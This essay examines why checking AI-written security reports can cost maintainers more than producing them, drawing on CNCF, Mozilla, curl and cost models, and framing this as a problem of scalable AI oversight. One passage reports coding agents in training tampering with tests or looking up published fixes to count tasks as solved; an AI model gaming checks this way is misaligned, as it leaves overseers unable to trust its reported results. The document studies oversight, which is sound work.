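# When checking an AI system's output costs more than producing it: the case of AI security reports

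## How a security report is checked, and why AI oversight depends on such checks

A security report is a claim, sent to the people responsible for a piece of software, that the software has a flaw an attacker could use. Until recently, writing a convincing one took some skill. In April 2026 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and many other open-source projects, warned that people without expertise can now use AI models to find real vulnerabilities with little effort, and can produce convincing but invalid reports just as easily. Somebody still has to find out which reports are valid, and a single low-quality report can take hours to days to evaluate. Researchers who study the supervision of AI systems have worried for years about this kind of situation, in which a machine produces work quickly and a person cannot easily tell whether the work is any good.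 Software security is a useful place to study it because the problem has already arisen there and people can often settle whether a report is correct by running the program.

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. Most bugs are only a nuisance. A bug is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it to do harm, given what the software is supposed to protect and from whom. In an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and reuse, maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide what goes into the code and answer security reports.

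In this invented example, two volunteers maintain a small library for reading image files, and a photo-sharing site runs it on every picture its visitors upload. An image file may contain a caption, preceded by a number giving the caption's length in bytes. One function in the library sets aside 256 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies in as many bytes as that number specifies. If the number is 4,000, the copy runs past the end of the space and overwrites adjacent memory. Programmers call this classic memory error a buffer overflow. It usually crashes the program, but in bad cases an attacker who carefully chooses the overflowing bytes can take control of the program.

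A static analyzer, a program that looks for bugs by reading code without running it, might flag such a flaw because there is no length check near the copy. A fuzzer might find it by running the library on huge numbers of randomly altered image files until one causes a crash. A person might read the code, perhaps hoping for a bug bounty, the reward that some companies and projects pay for valid reports, or might ask an AI model to read it. Each method yields only a candidate, a suspected flaw that nobody has checked, which becomes a report when somebody sends it to the maintainers. A fuzzer's candidate comes with a file that crashed the program, an analyzer's with a line number and a warning, and a model's with whatever the user asked for, which may be no more than a few fluent paragraphs.

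A second library could be identical to the first except that, three functions earlier, a line of code rejects any file whose caption is longer than 200 bytes. The copying function has the same flaw, but no oversized caption reaches it. A report about the second library could match the report about the first word for word, but it would be a false positive.

### What the maintainers do with the report

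Triage means deciding whether a report is real, new, relevant to security and urgent. The first step is to find the code and check whether the function exists in the current version and does what the reporter describes. Sometimes triage ends there. In both of the invented libraries it continues, because the function exists and copies without checking.

Next the maintainer tests the claim. A good report includes a reproducer, or proof of concept, which is an input or small program that triggers the claimed failure. Here, one malformed image would be enough. The maintainer builds the library with a sanitizer, a build option that makes a program stop and print details when it misuses memory. They then open the image with that build and read the output. If the reporter didn't attach an image, the maintainer has to construct one from a description that may be wrong.

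Even an attached reproducer needs careful checking. CNCF has seen proofs of concept that do not compile, and others that are only unit tests, which call one function in isolation without running the application. It is also easier for a model to write code similar to the target and attack that than to attack the target itself, and CNCF takes this as a hint that the real application is not vulnerable in practice. With the second library, for example, a model could copy the unsafe function without the length check and pass the copy a long caption, which would make it crash every time.

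So the maintainer has to ask about reachability, that is, whether input an attacker controls can get to the faulty code in real use. This means tracing the routes by which an image travels from the outside world to the copying function. In the second library the trace turns up the 200-byte limit and the report is dead. (Three functions is a kind example. In a large project the check may sit in a different file, or in a different program.)

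If the flaw still seems real, the maintainer checks whether it has already been reported. Two reporters can describe one flaw in different words or blame different lines for it, so a text search can miss duplicates. The maintainer then checks the flaw against the project's threat model, which states what the project assumes an attacker can do and what the software is meant to protect. For example, CNCF says that if a program already requires root access (full administrative control of the machine), using it to take privileged actions is not a vulnerability. Whether the image library's overflow is a vulnerability depends on whose files the library opens. The photo site's files come from strangers, but in a tool that opens only files its own user has just made, the same overflow is probably just a bug worth fixing.

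Rating severity means judging a flaw's consequences. A crash in a desktop viewer wastes a minute of somebody's time, while control of the photo site's server could expose every visitor's pictures. The maintainer has to estimate how reliably an attacker could trigger the flaw, in which configurations, and what the attacker could do with it. CNCF advises projects to have a clear explanation, a proof of concept and a severity rating before passing a vulnerability to the person who owns the code. That person writes a fix, tests that the malformed image no longer does damage and that ordinary captions still load, and releases a new version, which users have to install. By April 2026 many projects were stuck at triage, and Kubernetes, with its more sophisticated processes, was starting to get stuck on the fixes too.

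Few maintainers strictly follow this order, and a sensible one starts with the checks that take the least work. A real vulnerability has to pass every check, and the maintainer does not know beforehand which ones a false report will fail.

### The assumption that evaluating is easier than doing

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge unaided. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the question of how a weak verifier can check the outputs of more powerful systems. Its example is a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers yes or no, for each of a list of laws, to whether the company broke it. An expert could check the answers by reading everything, but that is very expensive for one training label. Developers train models on such labels, so wrongly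 accepting a bad answer also teaches the model to give more of them.

Much of the field relies on an assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", meaning that it takes less labor or effort, or fewer insights. The paper describes a scheme in which a person judges the outcomes of an AI agent's behavior, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgments, and the agent trains against the predictions. The scheme is worth using if the assumption holds. People can then train agents to do things that people could not do themselves, and use each agent to help them evaluate the next one on a harder task.

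Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, where solving means trying many candidates but checking a finished grid is trivial. Leike and colleagues use an example from complexity theory, the problem of finding a round trip through a network of towns and roads that visits every town exactly once. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every network, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it on the map. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check NP, and the class of problems that are quick to solve P. Most believe that the two classes differ.

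Leike and colleagues allowed for exceptions to the assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than producing it. A yes-or-no answer, such as the answer to "Is this program vulnerable?", may be no easier to evaluate than to work out. They thought that also asking for an explanation would rescue the assumption, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike observed that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large body of code, but that if another model points out a potential bug, judging whether it is real is much easier than finding it would have been. An AI-written security report is an explanation that points out a potential bug, yet maintainers are overwhelmed by such reports, so what is typically true of explanations seems not to hold here.

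The best-known objection to the idea that checking is easier than producing predates the flood of AI security reports. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth argued that this intuition comes from a biased sample. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so a proof that P differs from NP would show only that checking is easier than solving among such problems. Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

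Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop several of the main proposals for scalable oversight, replied under the post that a person who asks for a halting program can send back any program that does not obviously halt. Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary, who will look for work that fools the person as well as the test. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. Christiano agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is harder. But he said that while it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, it is in practice quite easy to verify a *correct* claim that it has one, and AI systems can supply such claims. He asked for a counterexample, a vulnerability that stays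 hard to verify after somebody has pointed it out, and reported that entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, were fairly easy even for laypeople to recognize once explained. Wentworth thought the lack of counterexamples was weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice them. Christiano replied that in software, a person who cannot persuade anyone by argument can still demonstrate a working attack.

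For correct claims, Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange. But maintainers receive a mixture of correct and incorrect claims, and the exchange barely covers the effort of dealing with the incorrect ones.

The disagreement matters because how much work people can safely delegate depends on which side is right. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth named ease of verification as the main source of his and Christiano's differing views on AI. He argued that if checking is hard, delegated work will be bad in ways the person delegating it never notices. A comment below the post describes a contractor who delivers a large chunk of C code to a buyer who wants to know that it has no security holes. Formal verification tools are meant to establish this, but specifying exactly what it should do can take as much work as writing the code.

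### What the recent evidence supports

The generation-verification gap is the difference in cost or difficulty between producing an answer and checking it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out that the term covers at least three things: recognizing a fact versus recalling it, checking a computation versus performing it, and appreciating good work versus making it. In their experiments with invented facts, language models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. After training on a changed version of the fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one too.

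Weak checkers in mathematics also tend to mark work as correct. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people spent more than 500 hours marking the individual steps of AI-written solutions to very hard problems, and models then marked the same steps. Three leading models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, marked their own steps correctly more often than they had produced correct steps. That is evidence for the old assumption that checking is easier than producing, but a model that marks every step as correct is right exactly as often as the steps are, so only the margin above that level reflects skill at checking. Weaker models came close to marking every step as correct. On a score that penalizes one-sided marking, where random guessing gets 50, GPT-5 got 86 and GPT-4.1 got 25.

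Two developers of AI models have reached nearly opposite conclusions about verifying code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe an automated reviewer at OpenAI. They argue that verifying code can take less work than writing it, because writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting a proposed one usually takes only a few targeted checks. Using a small fraction of the computation spent writing the code, their reviewer caught a large share of the serious problems that people had already confirmed. They add that a test made up of known problems cannot show whether the reviewer's new findings are right. Someone has to check those findings, just as a maintainer has to check a security report.

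*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that for coding agents, the classical intuition that checking a solution is easier than producing one "is being inverted". Capable models produce sophisticated solutions with little difficulty, but every available check only approximates what the user wanted, which users seldom write down in full. Agents in training also learn to exploit the gap between the check and the user's intent. On three variants of a well-known software-repair benchmark, 28.57 percent of tasks were counted as solved through shortcuts such as looking up the published fix or tampering with the tests. The team reduced this to 0.56 percent by filtering out badly specified tasks and monitoring how the agent worked.

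The gap between the cost of checking and the cost of producing can be even wider outside programming. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of AI-written misinformation, reports that generating a false article with the cheapest models costs about 0.1 cents, while having an AI agent fact-check it costs more than 20 cents.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A mathematical solution contains nearly everything the checker needs. A fact-checker has to look for evidence and pay for each search. Checking a coding task requires knowing what the user intended, which may not be written down. The checker's advantage shrinks or disappears when the checker has to supply what the producer left out.

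Some AI work is harder to check than a security report, whose claims can at least be tested against a running program. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith expects evaluation to be hardest for conceptual research, where the only test is "humans think about it."

### Why false claims take longer than true ones

Let V(x) mean that an attacker can supply the input x and that x makes the program violate one of its guarantees. A reporter who claims a vulnerability claims that at least one such input exists, ∃x V(x). Leike and colleagues used the same form for their whole scheme, in which the agent proposes an x and the person evaluates it. If the claim is true, the reporter can attach an x. For the first image library, x is a file with a 4,000-byte caption, and a maintainer who opens it sees the crash and the line responsible within minutes. The maintainer still has to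 think about reachability, threat model and severity, but now has a specific input to examine.

If the claim is false, no such x exists and the reporter has nothing to attach. To reject the claim with certainty, the maintainer must prove that no input does the damage, ∀x ¬V(x). Trying one long caption on the second library and seeing no crash does not prove this, since a different variant of the format might take another path through the code. The maintainer has to find the 200-byte limit and then confirm that it applies on every route to the copying function. The finished argument fits in two sentences, but finding it takes nearly all of the work, and a reporter who had done that work would not have sent the report.

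When a security report makes an unsupported claim, the maintainer who checks it has to do the searching, because the model's user can produce a plausible paragraph in a few seconds. This is the reverse of the usual reason for thinking evaluation is easy. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives that reason explicitly, saying that generation searches a vast space of possibilities and evaluation does not. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which is about researchers who delegate their work to AI agents, describes checking in a way that fits triage well. The checker has to form a picture of what the work should do, trace each step against it, and decide whether each departure is harmless or a real error.

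Better models alone will not solve this either. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes this argument about scientific claims. A better generator lets one person produce many more plausible items with little extra effort, but somebody must still apply even a better verifier to each one, and anyone can keep using the worse generator.

Christiano's answer to the halting problem, to send back whatever is not obviously right, does apply to security reports. Instead of searching for an input that triggers the flaw, a maintainer can ask the reporter for one. CNCF in effect recommends this when it says that reporters who send no proof of concept should expect low priority. The rule moves the work to the person making the claim, who can do it more easily if the claim is true. The drawback is that an honest reporter may have no proof of concept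 to send, because some real flaws are hard to reproduce even for a programmer who knows exactly what they are, and some models refuse to write exploits.

The claim that a program has no vulnerabilities is the hardest to check. Even a false report of a vulnerability names a function, which limits the search. In *SoK*, a survey of the guarantees that security methods can offer, Böhme (2024) compares "this system is secure" with "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes but no number of white ones confirms. A thorough search that finds nothing should lower suspicion somewhat, so Böhme overstates the case in writing that a tool's failure to find flaws has no bearing on whether any exist. But a search can only cover the kinds of harm that somebody thought of. Log4j, a widely used logging component, had a feature that could fetch and load code from another server. The danger seemed obvious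 only after attackers exploited the feature through text they had arranged for a program to log. Mathematical proof can exclude errors of a stated kind within a stated model of the system, but somebody must still specify the errors and the model.

People and models find it easier to object to something present than to notice something absent. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and asked language models to review them. The models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Reviewers of a list of a program's vulnerabilities face the same difficulty, and an empty list contains nothing to object to. One commenter on Wentworth's post described a cycle in which an AI system reports a problem, the programmers fix it, and the system reports another, without the programmers ever having reason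 to believe that all is well. Trębacz and colleagues, whose reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025, call over-reliance a serious risk because a team may start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee.

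## The arithmetic of checking

When a check takes hours, some findings are not worth checking, even if a few of them are true. Trębacz and colleagues had to decide which findings OpenAI's automated code reviewer should show to programmers. They wanted findings that maximize this expression:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that a finding is right, and P(incorrect) is one minus that. The cost saved is whatever the team avoids by learning of a real problem now, such as days spent tracing a failure after release. The cost of human verification isn't multiplied by a probability, because the reader has to check the finding whether it turns out right or wrong. The cost of a false alarm is the further damage a wrong finding does, for example when a programmer changes code that already worked, or trusts the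 next finding less.

Suppose a check takes 2 hours, a real finding saves 20 hours, and a false alarm wastes 1 hour on top of the check. If a share p of the findings is right, checking a finding saves a net average of 20p − 2 − (1 − p) hours, or 21p − 3. Checking therefore saves time overall if more than one in seven findings (about 14 percent) is right. In general, if a check takes V hours, a real finding saves S hours, and a false alarm wastes an extra F hours, the break-even precision is (V + F) / (S + F).

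The break-even point depends heavily on how long the check takes. If good evidence cuts the check to 15 minutes, break-even falls to 6 percent, and if the check takes 8 hours, it rises to 43 percent. Once a check takes longer than a true finding saves, break-even passes 100 percent and the finding is not worth showing even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook. They accepted that their reviewer would miss some real problems so that it would raise fewer false alarms. For the automated checks they use in training, where no person has to read each alarm, they accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real problems.

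The expression has only one verification cost, although false reports usually take longer to check than true ones. The extra time can go into the false-alarm term. If a true report takes half an hour to check and a false one takes four hours, each false alarm adds 4.5 hours to the basic half-hour check (3.5 hours of extra checking plus the 1 hour already in the term), and break-even rises from 14 to 20 percent.

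Better reports do not necessarily improve the balance. Willison (2026), in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, quotes Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, on how much the imbalance between reports that take little effort and replies that take a lot changed within a few months, as the reports became good. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, has also seen quality rise, but in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) he puts the work at hours to days per issue and says that better reports take longer. If precision rises from 10 to 30 percent while the average check goes from 2 hours to 8, a project in the example above loses more on each report than before.

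Near the break-even point, a small change in quality reverses the decision. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and choose how thoroughly to check the result. The worker spends resources on using the AI, checking its output, and redoing the task whenever a check finds an error. Small changes in the worker's or the AI's ability can make the worker switch abruptly from checking the output to accepting it unchecked.

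OpenAI pays for both the reviewer and the programmers who read its findings, and it benefits when they fix a problem. A volunteer maintainer spends their own time checking reports, including false alarms, while most of the benefit of a fix goes to the software's users, who may never hear about the flaw.

### Five costs and who pays them

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) gives the total cost of an AI-assisted bug-hunting campaign as C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T, for generation, validation, impact, remediation and triage. The last column of the table below shows who can do the work at each stage.

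| Cost | Work | Grows with | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Running the model and its tools | Number of runs | Sender |
| Validation | Reproducing the failure, discarding false and duplicate candidates | Number of candidates | Sender or maintainer |
| Impact | Establishing whether and how an attacker could use the flaw | Number of real flaws | Sender or maintainer |
| Remediation | Preparing a patch, tests and an explanation | Number of real flaws | Sender or maintainer |
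| Triage | Prioritizing, disclosing, reviewing and shipping the fix | Number of real flaws | Maintainer |

The cost of generation is the price of the tokens (the units of text in which developers charge for model use) plus the cost of tools and computers. Each of the other four costs is the number of items times the hours per item times an hourly wage. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of one validated finding by adding the costs of generation and validation, then dividing by the number of candidates that turn out to be real.

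Suppose that a candidate flaw costs $10 to generate and $100 to check, and that one in five is real. Each real flaw then costs ($10 + $100) / 0.2, or $550. If a cheaper model cuts the cost of generation to $0.10, the figure falls to $500.50, a saving of 9 percent. But if only one in ten of the cheaper model's candidates is real, the figure rises to $1,001. Pesoli and colleagues warn of this when they discuss replacing an expensive model with a cheap one.

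If a sender skips validation, their own cost per real flaw falls from $50 to 50 cents. With a $500 bounty, sending unchecked candidates used to be profitable only if more than one in 50 was real, but now more than one in 5,000 is enough. At one in 5,000, a maintainer who checked the reports would spend $500,000 for each real flaw. When only generation gets cheaper, the total cost of finding a flaw hardly changes, but the sender has much less reason to be selective.

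The triage term understates a maintainer's burden because Pesoli and colleagues multiply triage hours by accepted findings only. A maintainer who received a hundred false reports and no true ones would have a triage term of zero. Their text does acknowledge that even a false positive can be burdensome when it takes up an expert's attention. Assigning the whole validation term to the maintainer whenever the sender has not validated the reports would correct the formula. Companies budget for those hours, but many open-source maintainers work them on nights and weekends. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want whoever runs the search to pay for generation, validation and remediation before reporting anything, and they propose judging such campaigns by accepted fixes per hour of maintainer time.

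Outsiders can seldom calculate that ratio, because most announcements give only the number of flaws found. Pesoli and colleagues list sixteen fields that a campaign should publish. Several are counts of raw candidates, candidates left after removing duplicates, reports sent, and findings accepted. Others cover precision, severity, exploitability, the evidence attached, and whether a patch and a test exist. Hours of validation, impact assessment and maintainer review are separate fields. The rest describe the search itself, covering the computing cost, the engineering around the model, the time to the first useful finding, and the number of runs with the cost of the failed ones.

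The cost of finding a bug should include the runs that failed. Anthropic reported that the run in which its Mythos Preview model found a bug in the OpenBSD operating system cost under $50. But nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, and the whole campaign of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000. It produced "several dozen" findings. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if this means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833, not counting any time spent on it by people outside the company.

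### Firefox and the $315 scan

In early 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Of these, 22 were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity, so there were about five reports for every vulnerability and eight for every severe one. Neither company published its validation hours, so Pesoli and colleagues assumed half an hour to two hours per report at $100 to $250 an hour. At those rates, validating all 112 reports would cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. They present this range as a check on orders of magnitude. They guess that the model cost $5,000 to $20,000, so validation could easily have cost as much as the model did.

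The true figure probably lies toward the lower end. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, the reports came with small test cases that let its engineers verify each issue quickly. Of the 112 reports, 22 described vulnerabilities. Mozilla says the other 90, or 80 percent, were bugs, most of which it has now fixed, so they were not false alarms in the ordinary sense.

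This changes the arithmetic a good deal, assuming as before that each check takes 2 hours and each vulnerability found saves 20 hours. If the other 90 reports count as false alarms that each waste a further hour, Mozilla gains 126 hours overall. If each of the 90 instead saves a modest 2 hours, the gain is 396 hours. Estimating P(correct) therefore requires first deciding what a report must get right to count as correct.

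Anthropic had started by validating bugs itself. By the time its researchers had confirmed and submitted the first one, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk without validating each finding. This moved the validation work to Mozilla, but Mozilla had invited it and had paid security engineers.

The second case comes from a vendor. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* ends by recommending the monitoring of running applications, the kind of product the company sells. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan a business application of 1.8 million lines. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high severity. Contrast put a security engineer's time at $72 an hour and assumed 30 minutes per finding:

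$72 × ½ hour × 3,560 findings ≈ $128,000

That is 1,780 hours, nearly a year of one engineer's work, at about 400 times the cost of the scan. Contrast calls the 30-minute figure conservative but reports no measurement to support it, and it concedes that many of the findings were not worth triaging.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, who spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm from a static analyzer. At that pace, Contrast's bill would be $43,000 to $85,000. At 2 hours per finding, the bottom of Stenberg's "hours to days", it would exceed $500,000. Tencent's developers were reading alarms about their company's own code, while curl's maintainers have to work out what a stranger is claiming. Reading only the 1,000 high-severity findings, at ten minutes each, would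 still cost $12,000, or 38 times as much as the scan. Contrast's conclusion that review costs far more than scanning therefore holds under any reasonable assumption, but the $128,000 figure depends on the time assumed per finding. A sensible engineer would also start by reading fifty findings at random, for $1,800 at Contrast's rates, and stop if none of them was any good.

Contrast also tried a more careful scan, in which specialized agents each looked for one class of flaw and traced data through the program, and the findings were better. Extrapolating from a partial run, the company estimated that scanning the whole application would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model fees and $65,000 to $150,000 including review, which implies roughly $22,000 to $43,000 for review. It concludes that smarter AI merely shifts the cost. That is fair at the prices of the test, but model prices, unlike engineers'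 salaries, tend to fall. If model fees fell tenfold, the careful scan would cost about $26,000 to $54,000 including review, while the crude one would still cost about $128,000. Spending more on generation would then be a good way to save on checking, provided that the same person pays for both.

### What the formulas leave out

A duplicate report saves nothing, even if it is correct, because somebody else has already reported the flaw. Duplicates are common now because, as Stenberg notes, different people run the same tools on the same code. If a third of the correct reports are duplicates, the average saving in the first example drops from 20 hours to about 13, and break-even precision rises from 14 to 21 percent. Repeated scans also add work. When Contrast Security ran its simple scanner three times on the same 50,000 lines of code, about half of the distinct findings appeared in only one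 run, so every new scan brought new findings to triage.

The formulas also assume that each check can begin at once. A maintainer who has 10 hours a week for security reports, and needs 2 hours for each, can handle five. If six arrive every week, the backlog grows by one a week, and after a year a new report waits about ten weeks. A report of a real vulnerability waits as long as a false one, unless somebody can tell them apart without checking them. The formulas count the 2 hours spent checking the sixth report, but not the delay to every report behind it.

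The hours also don't account for tiredness. Stenberg's slides mention the "mental taxation" of triage and the burnout from having to say "This isn't real" many times a day. A tired maintainer is more likely to dismiss a real flaw, but all of these formulas assume that a check gives the right answer. A wrong dismissal loses the saving and may do further harm, since the next person to report the same flaw may be told that the project has already looked into it. To reduce this risk, Tencent has a second reviewer examine each alarm that a developer marks as false, so false alarms get more human attention than the figure of 10 to 20 minutes suggests.

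*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models a software vendor's total costs as the sum of bounties, triage, and break-ins by attackers who find a flaw first. It assumes that triage costs are proportional to how hard outside researchers search. Rules against spam, such as requiring a working proof of concept, burden researchers but not attackers. In the paper's main example, these rules shrink the pool of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If triage were free, the vendor's costs would rise by 9 percent because attackers would find flaws first more often. As the assumed triage burden grows, this loss shrinks to almost nothing, and beyond a threshold the vendor gains from the rules. The threshold is in units that exist only inside the model, so a real project cannot use it to tell whether the rules would help. But cutting the number of reports also lets attackers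 find more flaws first, and a project that counts only the hours it saves will miss that loss.

### Is human checking the scarce input?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that as AI makes work cheap, growth comes to depend on how much of that work people can verify. Each task in their model has two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify it is

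wage × feedback delay / experience

where the feedback delay is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and experience is what lets an expert judge without waiting. For a report with a working reproducer the delay is minutes. For the claim that a program has no vulnerabilities it may be years.

Firms automate a task when the machine costs less than the worker, and they verify the result only if they can afford to. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the Runaway Risk Zone. They expect this zone to grow, partly because people gain experience by doing the work. In their equations, experience levels off at the hours of work and practice divided by the rate at which skill fades, so automating the work eventually removes the people who could check it.

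Catalini and colleagues assume these curves rather than fitting them to data, and their central assumption is that checking is tied to human time. This is partly true by definition, because once a machine can carry out a check, such as running a unit test, they count it as ordinary execution, which leaves only human work as verification. The amount of checking left for humans matters more than the definition, and in security it has been shrinking.

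At Tencent, Du and colleagues tested language models on 433 alarms, 328 of them false. The best method, which combined a model with conventional program analysis, removed 94 to 98 percent of the false alarms, leaving about 7 to 20, and kept most of the real bugs. Across all the methods, the cost per alarm ranged from a tenth of a cent to 12 cents. The study covered only three common types of bug, and human reviewers had supplied the right answers. The software company Elastic has built an AI system for a harder job, triaging incoming security reports, at about $2 each. Its verdicts matched those of the company's engineers on 85 percent of 764 reports with known outcomes, but not on the other 115 or so, and a person still makes the final decision on every report.

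Catalini and colleagues foresee such systems and call them an illusion, because a model that checks another model's work may miss the same errors. They represent this with a penalty for correlated errors, which they simply assume is large. Contrast's experience partly supports this worry. It had models from three developers vote on a set of findings, and its engineers still judged half of the findings that survived to be false. But a crash under a sanitizer doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, so the worry applies less to claims that a program can test. For security reports, the evidence supports a weaker version of the thesis, in which human time is still scarce but increasingly goes to the reports that automated checks could not settle.

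The paper also argues that markets will supply too little verification, because each firm pays the full cost of its own checks but bears only part of the damage when unchecked work fails. In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners of AI systems do not necessarily buy too little verification. If firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification could even leave society better off. With common risk, verification has a further benefit, because it makes losses less likely. Moving some spending from AI capacity to verification also helps, even where extra verification on its own would not. Open-source security looks much more like the case with common risk, since one flawed library can be part of thousands of products. Unlike in either model, the firms that depend on the library often leave the checking to a volunteer, which makes the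 shortage worse.

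## Why developers stop reading noisy code analyzers

According to the break-even arithmetic, reading findings can be worthwhile even when most of them are wrong, but in practice people give up much sooner. Most of the evidence comes from static analyzers, because companies have used them for decades and they produce large numbers of warnings, many of them wrong. Studies of these tools usually report a false-positive rate, the share of warnings that are wrong, so a rate of 30 percent is a precision of 70 percent.

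Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, describe how they turned an academic analyzer into a commercial product, Coverity, which had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. In their experience, a false-positive rate above 30 percent easily caused trouble, because people ignored the tool and real bugs got lost among the false ones. The company aimed for less than 20 percent on its established checks and usually chose to raise fewer false alarms rather than find more bugs. The order of the warnings also mattered. If the first three or so were false, customers tended to decide that the tool was no good. A stupid false alarm did extra damage because it embarrassed whoever had argued for buying the product.

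Coverity's staff learned much of this during sales trials. An engineer would visit a company, run the tool on millions of lines of unfamiliar code, and present the results soon afterwards, with no time to pick out the good ones. Programmers sometimes rejected real bugs. When the tool flagged a set of buffer overflows, one programmer wrongly insisted that the C language standard lets a program write one element past the end of an array. After a heated argument, the programmer proposed that they agree to disagree. The staff found that arguing lost sales, so they tried to get as many people as possible to attend, hoping a respected colleague would recognize the bug and say so.

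Developers who did not understand a warning commonly labeled it a false positive and moved on. Coverity responded by dropping some checks. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, which depend on the order in which simultaneous parts of a program act, because they were too hard to explain to many users, even though they were not too hard to find. Christiano's observation that a correct claim about a security flaw is easy to verify therefore holds only when the reader is willing and able to follow the explanation.

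### How false alarms bury real bugs

Bessey and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which low trust in a tool leads people to label complex bugs as false positives, which lowers trust further. An invented example shows how this can happen even if the tool never gets worse.

Suppose an analyzer produces 100 warnings, and 70 of them describe real bugs. A developer can recognize 40 of those bugs in five minutes each, but the other 30 take half an hour each because the failure depends on code in several files. A developer who spends up to half an hour on every warning will find that the tool is right 70 percent of the time. But if the first few warnings happen to be false, the developer may decide that five minutes each is enough. The 30 harder bugs then look like false alarms, and the tool seems to be right only 40 percent of the time, which appears to justify even quicker checks. At one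 minute each, the developer recognizes perhaps 15 of the real bugs and concludes that 85 percent of the warnings are false, when only 30 percent are.

A developer who wrongly dismisses a bug is unlikely to notice, since the bug looks just like a correctly dismissed false alarm until the program fails. Complicated bugs are the first to be dismissed, and a person reading the code unaided is also likely to miss them. Storing the verdicts can make the error permanent. Coverity automatically reapplied each user's stored verdicts when the same warning came up in a later run, which saved people from dismissing the same false alarm every night but also preserved wrong dismissals.

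Removing false alarms would slow this cycle but not stop it, because a correct warning that nobody understands can also start it. Bessey and colleagues at first expected better technology to eliminate false positives, but gave up that hope for this reason.

Coverity's staff saw customers who distrusted the tool and customers who rejected real bugs, but they did not time anyone's reading, so the claim that distrust shortens each look is an inference. The 30 percent figure is also a judgment from experience, and they give no count to support it. They acknowledge the problem of drawing lessons from a single company.

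According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018), developers at Google have a strong bias toward ignoring analyzers, and false positives or poor reporting give them a justification for doing nothing. If this is right, false alarms are partly an excuse, and better precision would win back fewer readers than the vicious cycle implies.

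### What developers say they will tolerate

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Sixteen were professionals at a large company and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. All 20 thought using analyzers was beneficial, but 19 complained that the results were hard to understand. Seventeen had trouble customizing the tools, 15 said the tools fitted badly into their workflow, and 9 wanted better support for teams. Fourteen complained about the output, a category that includes false positives and large numbers of warnings. Some said that false alarms and long lists would bother them less if the tools presented the results better.

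Nineteen participants complained about unclear results and 14 about false alarms, but these counts include even mild complaints, so they don't prove that unclear results do more harm. The interviewers had also explained the aims of their research at the start, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged participants to say what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

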